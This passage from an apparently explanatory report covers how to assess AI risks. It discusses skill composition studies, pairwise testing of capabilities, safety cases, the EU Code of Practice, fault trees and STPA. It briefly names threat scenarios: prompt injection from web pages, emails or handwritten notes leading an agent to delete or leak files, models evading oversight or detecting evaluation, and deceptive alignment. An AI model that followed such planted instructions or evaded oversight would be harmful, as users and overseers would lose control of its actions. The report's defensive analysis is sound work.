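Analysts would need only a list of single capabilities if they could predict from it how those capabilities would perform together. Arora and Goyal (2023) offered some theoretical support for such predictions in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*. They argued that a growing model should become competent at combinations of skills at about the same scale as it becomes competent at the individual skills.

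*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tested models by choosing skills at random from a list and asking for text that used all of them. GPT-4, then the leading model, did reasonably well with five skills at once. A list of only 100 skills contains about 75 million sets of five, and Yu and colleagues concluded from a similar calculation that GPT-4 was probably combining skills in ways it had not seen in training.

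Later experiments gave mixed results. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning made models much better at individual maths skills, often with more than 69% accuracy, but they usually failed at problems that needed two of those skills together. Liu, Xu and colleagues found in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) that showing a model examples of the simple tasks could make it worse at the combined task, because it had trouble recognising which skill belonged to which step.

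*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) reported more successful experiments, using puzzles in which a model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The researchers removed one pattern of arithmetic and its longer versions from the training puzzles, but the trained models could still solve puzzles that needed that pattern.

Part of the difference may lie in whether training included any combined problems. In *Select and Improve* (2026), models that had practised two-part problems learned harder ones through reinforcement learning, while models that had practised only the separate parts did not improve at all. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) reports that training on single steps helped only slightly with long chains of steps, while training on chains improved performance on both. The question isn't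 settled. *Select and Improve* acknowledges a conflict with earlier work in which reinforcement learning taught models to combine skills they already had, and Wang, Li and colleagues got large gains on multi-step algebra from practice on single steps.

The experiments in *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) show that predictions from separate tests can be badly wrong. The researchers taught small language models individual operations, such as moving the first digit of a number to the end or swapping neighbouring digits. Applied in that order, these turn 26647378 into 66473782 and then into 66747328. Other skills involved editing a name or a total in a record.

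For the record-editing tests, the researchers kept only pairs of skills that a model got right individually at least 90% of the time. If mistakes in the two skills were independent, the model should have got both right at least 81% of the time. When models had to apply both skills in a single call, their average success rates ranged from 1.1% to 7.6%. When they applied one skill, wrote down the result and applied the other in a second call, every model averaged at least 99%.

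The researchers also trained some skills alongside particular partners until the pairs worked well together. They then replaced the partners with newly trained versions of the same operations, each at least 90% accurate alone. The median success rate fell from 98.0% to 12.7% on one model and from 95.3% to 0.5% on another. The skills were not interchangeable even though they met the same specification when tested alone, whereas an engineer can usually replace a valve with any other that meets its specification.

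The models in this experiment had at most 7 billion parameters, and the skills were small add-ons rather than capabilities from ordinary training. Leading models can combine many abilities over long tasks, as GPT-6.2 Astra did when it broke into AISI's hardest simulated network, so the results are no reason to expect dangerous combinations to fail. They do give evaluators a reason not to estimate joint performance by multiplying the success rates of separate capabilities. They also show that a combination that fails in one call may succeed when a user splits the task into two, so an evaluator should try both before recording that the model can't do it.

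### Checking pairs and leaving the rest

Wisakanto and colleagues' framework covers combinations through aspect interaction analysis, in which assessors consider pairs of aspects and decide whether each pair makes a new harm possible, makes a known harm worse, or changes the kind of harm. The amount of work depends on how finely the assessors divide the system. The framework's four broad categories form six pairs, while its 61 aspects form 1,830, which would take one person about eight weeks at ten minutes a pair.

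For combinations of three or more aspects, the framework recommends working from threats that assessors already know or can imagine, instead of checking every combination. This is sensible, since 61 aspects form 35,990 triples. But Wisakanto and colleagues' example of a serious interaction involves three aspects: advanced logical reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a system. They say no two of these would make the same sophisticated attack possible. An assessor would probably think of this one anyway, because cyberattacks are a well-known threat. But assessors could miss an unfamiliar harm that needs three aspects, both when they check pairs and when they work from known threats.

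GovTech deals with combinations more briefly. Khoo and colleagues mention them as a common kind of residual risk, the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its controls. They tell organisations to evaluate this risk and add measures if it is unacceptable, but describe no procedure for finding the combinations. Organisations normally estimate residual risk by judging how much a control has reduced a risk they have already scored. A combination without a row has no such score, so the organisation can't judge whether its residual risk is acceptable.

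Vibe Coder's developers could improve their analysis by examining every pair and triple of capabilities. The 21 pairs would take an afternoon and the 35 triples another day. Kästner and colleagues note that software engineers often inspect pairs of components by hand, looking for shared resources, conflicting goals and places where one changes what the other depends on. With internet access and file management, for example, a prompt injection from a web page could make the agent delete files, or the agent could send private files to an outsider.

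This check is feasible because GovTech's capabilities are broad, but their breadth also makes it less thorough. Analysts who examine code execution alongside file management, for example, still have to think of many separate cases. Dividing code execution into 20 narrower capabilities would make each case clearer, but Vibe Coder would then have 26 capabilities and 325 pairs to check.

AI models could take on some of the extra work. In the study of ClawHub skills, two models from different companies judged all 200 sampled flags and agreed on 159. The human reviewer upheld all 159 of those verdicts, which suggests that people could focus on cases where two models disagree. However, the reviewer could see the models' answers before deciding, which may have made agreement more likely.

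### What software testing has learned about combinations

Software testers have found that most failures involve only a few conditions. For example, a microwave oven might fail only when the power is on "High" and the timer is at 20 minutes. Testing every pair of settings would reveal this failure, even if the oven had many other controls.

*Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) examined 329 error reports from a NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. One of those studies covered medical device recalls, and in the 109 cases with enough detail, testing every pair of settings could have detected 97% of the flaws. In early versions of a web browser and a web server, one or two conditions were enough to trigger more than 70% of the failures. None of the failures reviewed in the paper needed more than six conditions.

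One test can cover many combinations at once. Testing every setting of a device with three switches takes eight tests, but four are enough to cover every setting of every pair of switches: all off, and the three settings with exactly two switches on. Testers call such a set of tests a covering array. A device with 20 inputs and ten possible values for each has 10<sup>20</sup> settings, yet Kuhn and colleagues cite a tool that can cover every pair of values in 180 tests. Covering every set of four values might take about 20,000 tests.

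The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), where Kuhn worked, calls tests of all four-way to six-way combinations "effectively exhaustive", within reason. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* adds that such tests still aren't guaranteed to find every defect.

If the same pattern held for AI capabilities, the 10<sup>15</sup> combinations would matter much less. Engineers could test every on-off setting of every pair of capabilities with seven carefully chosen configurations for 13 capabilities, or nine for 50. They would still have to run a range of tasks in each configuration.

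Testers have applied combinatorial interaction testing to large language models and other machine-learning systems, according to *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026). *TestifAI* (2026) describes its use with several kinds of damage to a model's input at once, and notes that the method assumes most failures need only a few factors.

The assumption is most plausible for tools and permissions. An engineer can give an agent file access without internet access, then internet access without file access, then both, and compare the results. Engineers can't switch off a model's reasoning in the same way, but they can vary the tasks so that some need both reasoning and table-reading while others need only one. *Skill-Mix* did something similar with random sets of skills, and a covering array would ensure that the tests included every pair.

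The meaning of "every pair" depends on how the testers define the factors, as *M³-Test* (2026) points out for models that answer questions about images. Suppose testers can alter the image in five ways and the question in five ways, each at four levels of severity, which gives 20 versions of each. If they treat the image and the question as two factors, covering every pair takes all 400 combinations. If they treat the kind of change and its severity as separate factors, they have four factors, and 25 tests are enough. Both sets of tests cover every pair, but the smaller one could miss a failure that occurs only when a particular kind and severity of change to the image is combined with a particular kind and severity of change to the question. A claim to have tested every pair of capabilities would also depend on how the testers had divided the list of capabilities.

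The order of events is a further difficulty. Kuhn and colleagues warn that the method may work less well for software that depends on sequences of events, and AI agents often depend on them. An agent might save hidden instructions from an email on Monday and follow them when it pays a supplier on Friday. A test that only switches on email, memory and payments together might never produce that sequence.

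Testers also have to recognise a failure when it happens. Some failures, such as a microwave that stops working, are obvious without a list of forbidden outcomes. But if an agent reads a customer file and emails a summary to the wrong person, both actions may look successful in its log. Combinatorial testing would test the two capabilities together, but somebody would still have to decide beforehand what the agent must not do with them.

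There isn't yet a record of AI failures comparable to the software studies, which counted the conditions that each real fault needed. *When Safe Skills Collide* lists ten forbidden combinations of abilities, chosen in advance and largely from known threats. Seven involve two abilities and three involve three. Each three-ability combination contains one of the forbidden pairs, so a check of pairs would find all ten. This resembles the pattern in the software studies, but a list chosen this way can't show how many abilities are needed for harms that nobody has yet listed.

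The software results therefore give a developer good reason to test every pair of tools and permissions, and every triple where the consequences could be severe, but they don't justify calling such tests effectively exhaustive for an AI model. Even for ordinary software, the studies count faults without weighting them by harm, so the few per cent that pairwise tests would miss could include the most serious.

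### Fewer combinations by design

Because nobody can list every interaction between capabilities, Kästner and colleagues think the most powerful strategy is to design systems that limit those interactions, for example by isolating capabilities from each other. If Vibe Coder's developers split its seven capabilities between two agents that could not communicate, with three in one and four in the other, the number of combinations would fall from 120 to 15. They could put internet access in one agent and private files in the other, so that neither could leak those files over the internet. This would work without anyone having to predict how a leak might happen.

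Complete isolation is seldom practical, because the capabilities usually have to work together. Developers could allow a single channel between the agents and check everything that passes through it. They would have to check ordinary-looking results as well as commands, since Xie and colleagues found that a file name or a favourable security report could be enough to start a harmful action.

Developers can also decide in advance what the system should do when its components produce conflicting outputs. Kästner and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car in which the cruise control, the emergency brake and the map may each indicate a different speed. The car can always use the lowest speed, even if its engineers didn't foresee the conflict. A company could similarly have its invoice system hold a payment whenever two checks give conflicting results. This would help with conflicts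 between capabilities but not with joint harm, in which every check may pass. For those cases, the analyst has to examine how the system controls its actions as a whole, because the problem doesn't appear in the row for any single capability.

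## What a capability-based analysis can support in a safety case

Suppose a developer has analysed a model capability by capability and wants to use the worksheet in a safety case, as evidence that the analysts missed nothing important. The argument for that conclusion has four premises:

1. The list of capabilities is complete.
2. The list of failures and hazards for each capability is complete.
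3. The analysis covers the harms that arise from capabilities in combination.
4. The system will not change before the next review.

If all four are true, the worksheet lists every way the model's capabilities could cause harm, and it will stay complete until the next review. The developer would still have to show that the safeguards against those harms are good enough.

Small doubts about each premise add up. If each of the four premises has a 90% chance of being true, and these chances are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. To be 95% confident in the conclusion, the developer would need to be about 98.7% confident in each premise. In practice the chances are probably not independent, since a capability missing from the list is also missing from every combination. The true figure may therefore be above 66%, but it can't be above 90%. Touzet and colleagues describe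 the same difficulty with assigning probabilities to safety cases in general.

### Weaker premises and what follows from them

For a general-purpose model, the premises are all hard to defend as stated. A short list of capabilities is too vague to analyse, while a long one has no clear end. There are also too many combinations of capabilities to manage, and giving the model a new tool can quickly add another row to the analysis. A developer could defend weaker versions of the premises, but each would support a weaker conclusion.

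| Premise | A version the developer might defend | What then follows |
|---|---|---|
| The capability list is complete | The list covers everything that the stated job requires | The analysis covers failures at that job, but not misuse or unexpected abilities |
| The failure lists are complete | Analysts checked each entry for named types of failure and tested a sample of realistic cases | Those failures are rarer than a stated rate in similar cases |
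| Combinations are covered | Engineers tested every pair of tools and permissions | No pair caused a forbidden outcome during the tests |
| The system will not change | The company has frozen the model version, prompt and tools, and has named the events that would reopen the analysis | The results hold for that configuration until one of those events happens |

A model can become more or less dangerous without any change to its weights or tools, because the world around it changes. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, points out that people keep finding new software vulnerabilities and patching old ones. What counts as an advanced cyber capability today may later be routine defensive practice.

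After weakening all four premises, a developer might write: "In version 4.1, with the payment tool and a limit of £5,000, we examined these 12 capabilities and all 66 pairs of them, and every failure we found has a safeguard." An auditor can check each part of this claim, but can't tell from a description of the search how much it missed.

A safety case can also use capabilities without a complete list of them. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks the capabilities that would pose unacceptable cyber risks. It breaks the main claim into narrower ones and attaches evidence to each. Suppose an attack on a power company requires finding a way through a well-defended network. If a model can't do that, it can't carry out the attack alone, whatever other capabilities the analysts have overlooked.

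An inability argument claims that a model cannot cause a particular harm because the harm requires a capability the model lacks. The model might not need that capability if a skilled human attacker supplies it and uses the model for the rest. If the model fails a test, that shows only that the testers did not elicit the capability. The argument also stops holding when models improve, as GPT-6 Astra's success on AISI's hardest simulated network showed.

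### Capabilities in official practice

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) gives developers a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act. Its safety and security chapter deals with "systemic" risks from the most advanced models. The chapter is intended for about 5 to 15 companies, according to its lead drafters in the Future of Life Institute's web edition, *Safety & Security Chapter*. An appendix lists 14 capabilities that could be sources of systemic risks, and these fall roughly into three groups.

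| Group | Capabilities in the Code |
|---|---|
| Close to a particular harm | Offensive cyber; chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and other weapons; serious infringement of fundamental rights; manipulation, persuasion and deception |
| General abilities of the model | Operating autonomously; learning new tasks; long-term planning and forecasting; reasoning about itself; evading human oversight; self-replication and self-improvement; automating AI research |
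| Ways of taking in information or acting | Handling several kinds of media; using tools; controlling physical systems |

This list's entries would make poor rows for an FMEA. Some overlap, since a model that reasons well about itself may be better at evading oversight, and none has a required level of performance. But unlike GovTech's list, this one covers a model's ability to detect that it is being evaluated, as an example of reasoning about itself.

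The list should be read as a minimum, since the glossary in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set. The appendix that contains the list also has ten propensities, such as a tendency to produce false information, and 13 affordances and other sources, such as access to tools and the number of users.

Companies that sign the Code start their search for risks with five types of risk, not with capabilities: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. They use the lists of capabilities, propensities and affordances to work out where those risks might come from. They must also consider four named risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Their testing must include open-ended tests for unexpected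 behaviour.

Capabilities matter more when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. For each systemic risk, the company normally defines measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. It has to leave a safety margin in case the model improves later or tests failed to bring out its full ability. It also has to state the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting the risk would no longer hold. Stating these conditions is a sensible replacement for the premise that the system will not change, because a regulator can use them to judge when to stop relying on the argument.

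The Code also lets a company treat a model as similarly safe to an earlier one if the company foresees no materially different route to harm, the new model scores no higher on simple tests of general and risk-related capabilities, and no known difference between the two would materially increase the risk. The company then doesn't have to list every failure of the new model. However, models with nearly equal scores can perform very differently, as Epoch's workplace tests showed, so the company also has to look for other differences.

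Developers' safety frameworks also rely on capabilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. One common element is the capability threshold, a level at which a specific capability would pose a severe risk and require new safeguards. According to a Frontier Model Forum report on capability assessments, these assessments usually target chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour. Some companies also track AI's ability to do AI research.

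A company can learn something important when a model crosses such a threshold, even if its list of thresholds is incomplete. But it can't infer that a model is safe because it crossed none, unless it has reason to think that it chose the right thresholds. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria and found that most scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. The frameworks tended to cover only predefined categories, which gives little reason for confidence that the thresholds are the right ones. The grades cover written commitments, so some companies may do more than they promise.

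In *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025) describe a repository of hazards that NVIDIA compiled from incident reports, market data and consultations. NVIDIA's engineers score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for likelihood, severity and how hard the hazard is to observe, much like a risk priority number in FMEA. NVIDIA considers the repository suitable "when we have a well-defined set of capabilities and a known use case". But for frontier models, it would add stress tests based on extreme but plausible scenarios, to look for risks that may be present.

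NVIDIA also places any model with a "wide-variety of undefined capabilities" in the highest of its five risk categories. A team can move the model down a category by testing it in a well-defined setting and then technically preventing its use anywhere else. As with the hospital model restricted to discharge letters, this makes the premise that the list is complete believable. (NVIDIA said in 2025 that it was not developing frontier models itself, so these were plans for a kind of product it did not yet make.)

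### Criticism of capability-centred safety cases

Specialists in safety engineering have objected to building safety cases for AI around capability tests. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) say that much of this work focuses on whether a finished model shows dangerous capabilities shortly before release. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made decisions throughout its development that reduced the chance of harm, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence.

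Under one proposal, developers would identify hazards from the start of a project until the system's retirement, and keep a log of each hazard and the response to it. A named risk owner would then accept the remaining risk or pay for more safeguards. The proposal includes a sketch of how this could work when the hazard is a model helping users with weapons. A model can give such help partly because its training data covers relevant topics, and developers can't remove all of that material. They can train the model to refuse, then add further training or safeguards because refusals are imperfect. The risk owner also has to accept side effects, such as a model that flatters its users more.

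An FMEA worksheet could serve as part of such a log if the developer started it early. An analyst who knew that a training set contained thousands of recorded phone calls might add a row for phone conversations before the model could hold one. This would be better than waiting for test results. But the aerospace comparison makes such predictions look easier than they are, because AI developers have no blueprint from which to predict what a training set will produce. The example safety case in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* covers only two hazardous events, weapons capabilities and deceptive alignment, so it leaves open how a developer would find the rest.

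Touzet and colleagues worry that a persuasive safety case may discourage people from looking for further risks. People who write a safety case look for enough evidence to make a credible argument, while people who model risks try to map the ways things could go wrong. They recommend using the results of risk modelling as evidence in the safety case, but not treating the safety case as a substitute for risk modelling. An FMEA is a form of risk modelling. Its rows can support a claim that the developer has identified the main hazards, but the developer should fill them in before knowing which claims the safety case will need.

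Another problem is that a capability threshold isn't expressed as an amount of risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) contrasts this with older industries. US aviation rules limit failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to one in a billion flight hours. British nuclear regulators regard a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable. AI developers mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk, which leaves out much of what determines the real risk, such as the number of attackers and how well their targets can defend themselves.

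Ziosi and colleagues offer no solutions, but several of their open questions bear on the completeness argument:

- How can developers tie their criteria for acceptable risk to actual harms?
- How can they systematically consider affordances, deployment settings and people's interactions with AI, as well as capabilities and propensities?
- How can they account for complex interactions and unknown risks?
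- How far should they rely on capability tests when making decisions about risk?

The argument has a gap concerning affordances and people. Even if all four premises were true, they would establish only that the analysts had found the harms that come from the model's capabilities. Ziosi and colleagues also repeat a warning from earlier research that a taxonomy can look complete when it isn't. A developer can check for omissions by searching again from a different starting point.

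### Working backwards from harms

An analyst can instead begin with a harm and ask what would have to happen for it to occur. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes a version of this for frontier models, in which analysts move from broad catastrophes to specific outcomes where a model might be useful to an attacker. Fault tree analysis is a more formal version. The analyst writes the harm at the top of a diagram and traces it back to its causes, marking whether several must occur together or any one is enough.

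In the company that pays invoices through a language model, the harm at the top might be "a fraudster receives a payment". One route needs three things to happen: a fraudster sends an invoice with altered bank details, the model doesn't notice, and nobody rings the supplier to check. Another route needs only a stolen password, which the fraudster uses to make the payment directly.

Suppose that in a given year there is a 50% chance that a fraudster sends such an invoice, a 10% chance that the model misses it and a 20% chance that nobody rings. The risk from that route is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1%. If the chance of a stolen password leading to a payment is 2%, and the two routes are independent, the total risk is just under 3%. A perfect model would remove only about a third of that total. An analyst working from a list of the model's capabilities would probably have found the altered invoice,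 but would have had little reason to consider the password.

Working backwards from a harm also makes combinations more manageable. The analyst looks only for combinations that lead to that harm, including those with three or more parts, and can ignore the millions that don't. A minimal cut set is a set of causes that is enough to produce the harm but wouldn't be if any one of them were removed. Engineers often give priority to sets with few causes because fewer things have to go wrong.

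Ziosi and colleagues classify FMEA as a backward method, while Touzet and colleagues classify it as a forward one. Both are partly right, because an analyst traces each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects. But the analyst starts with a unit, and so may find a harm that nobody had thought to put at the top of a fault tree.

A list of capabilities mainly helps analysts find failures they might miss when working backwards from known harms. An analyst who starts from invoice fraud might never notice that a new model can agree to a price over the phone without authority, but the failure is fairly obvious once phone calls have their own row. Lists of harms also tend to contain the harms that people already discuss, as Stelling and colleagues found with developers' frameworks, so working backwards from those lists can reproduce the same gaps. Ziosi and colleagues report that one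 backward method, the fishbone diagram, which shows causes branching off a central line, is poorly suited to risks with feedback, such as competition that leads each company to take more risk because the others do.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from how people and machines control a system. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) describes four stages. Analysts first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each process, the commands each controller gives and the feedback it gets. Next, they work out how each command could be unsafe. Finally, they ask why that might happen.

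The third stage uses four standard questions. At the invoice company, the finance manager can order the system to suspend payments. The answers for that command might be as follows.

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| The manager doesn't give it | Payments continue after a false invoice gets through |
| Giving it causes harm | The company misses a payment that keeps its insurance in force |
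| The manager gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order | Payments stop an hour after the warning, when the money has gone |
| It lasts for the wrong length of time | Payments resume before anyone has removed the false supplier |

Analysts then look for reasons the manager might delay. Suppliers might expect their money before the end of the quarter, or the warning might go to an inbox that nobody reads at weekends. The model's capabilities are the same in either case, so an analyst would not find these causes from a row about reading invoices.

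Mylius found similar problems by applying STPA to a published sketch of a safety case for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. After a security incident, staff might delay shutting down the agent because of commercial pressure to finish important work, and the security team might lack the authority to insist. This could happen even if all the software worked as designed. Mylius suggests using such findings to check whether an existing safety case has left anything out.

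The evidence that STPA finds more is suggestive. Mylius reports that two engineers at Google, working part-time for five months, used it to find defects in a service, and that an earlier analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That study examined service reliability, not a general-purpose model. The safety case sketch that Mylius examined was never meant to be exhaustive, so it was not a demanding comparison. Mylius also accepts that other systematic methods might have found the same causes. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapts STPA for AI and gives guidance on features that make AI systems harder to analyse, including uncertainty about what they can do.

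A list of capabilities helps STPA deal with that uncertainty. Analysts can draw an arrow in the control diagram only for an action or a source of feedback they know about. If nobody realises that the invoice system can phone suppliers, the diagram will have no arrow from the system to the suppliers' phones, and analysts won't ask the four questions about those calls. Analysts can also use capability tests to check whether a controller's assumptions are right. For example, a manager who wrongly believes that the model can't read handwriting may leave handwritten notes in a folder where the model could read an attacker's instructions in them.

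STPA also has trouble with harms outside anybody's control. If a criminal downloads a model and runs it on a private computer, the developer may be unable to issue commands or receive feedback. A capability analysis can still show the developer, before release, that the model would be useful to such a criminal.

### An estimate from two teams

A developer can use two independent searches to estimate how many failure modes both missed. Suppose two teams analyse the same system. One finds 40 failure modes and the other finds 30, and 20 appear on both lists. Together they have found 40 + 30 − 20, or 50, different failure modes.

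The second team found 20 of the first team's 40 failure modes, which is half. If it was equally likely to find any failure mode, the 30 it found in all should also be about half of the total. The estimated total is therefore 60. The two teams found 50 between them, so about 10 remain unfound. In general, the estimate is the product of the two teams' counts divided by the overlap, here 40 × 30 / 20. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way, by marking some, releasing them and counting how many turn up in a second catch.

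The estimate depends on what counts as the same failure. If one team writes "pays the wrong amount" and the other writes "misreads a decimal point", somebody has to decide whether these match. If only 15 of the 20 apparent matches are real, the estimated total rises to 80 failures, with 25 unfound. If there are actually 25 matches, it falls to 48, with three unfound. Vague boundaries between capabilities therefore affect the estimate as well as the list.

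A more serious difficulty is that some failures are easier to find than others. Suppose the system has 100 failure modes, 40 obvious and 60 obscure. The first team finds 32 obvious ones and 8 obscure ones, and the second finds 24 and 6. If the teams search independently within each group, they should have about 19 obvious failures and one obscure failure in common. Their counts would again be 40 and 30, with an overlap of 20. The formula would still estimate that 10 failures remain unfound, when the real number is 50.

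Shared blind spots have the same effect. Two teams that use the same list of capabilities, read the same incident reports and learned the method from the same people will tend to find the same failures, and this large overlap makes the search look nearly finished. If neither team could have found a certain kind of failure, such as a manager's reluctance to suspend payments, the estimate would be the same however many failures of that kind there were.

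The estimate also covers only failures that existed when the teams looked. If the company adds a payment tool the following week that introduces 15 new failure modes, the number unfound rises from 10 to 25, even if the original estimate was exactly right. For both reasons, a developer should usually present the 10 as a low estimate. It justifies further searching but is weak grounds for stopping, especially since the formula ignores severity.

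Giving the teams different methods reduces their shared blind spots but makes the estimate harder to interpret. Suppose one team works from capabilities and the other uses STPA, and they again find 40 and 30 failure modes but have only five in common. The formula then estimates 240 failure modes in total, with 175 unfound. That is probably too high, because each method tends to find failure modes that the other misses. But the teams would have found 65 distinct failure modes instead of 50, and the developer could start work on the extra 15.
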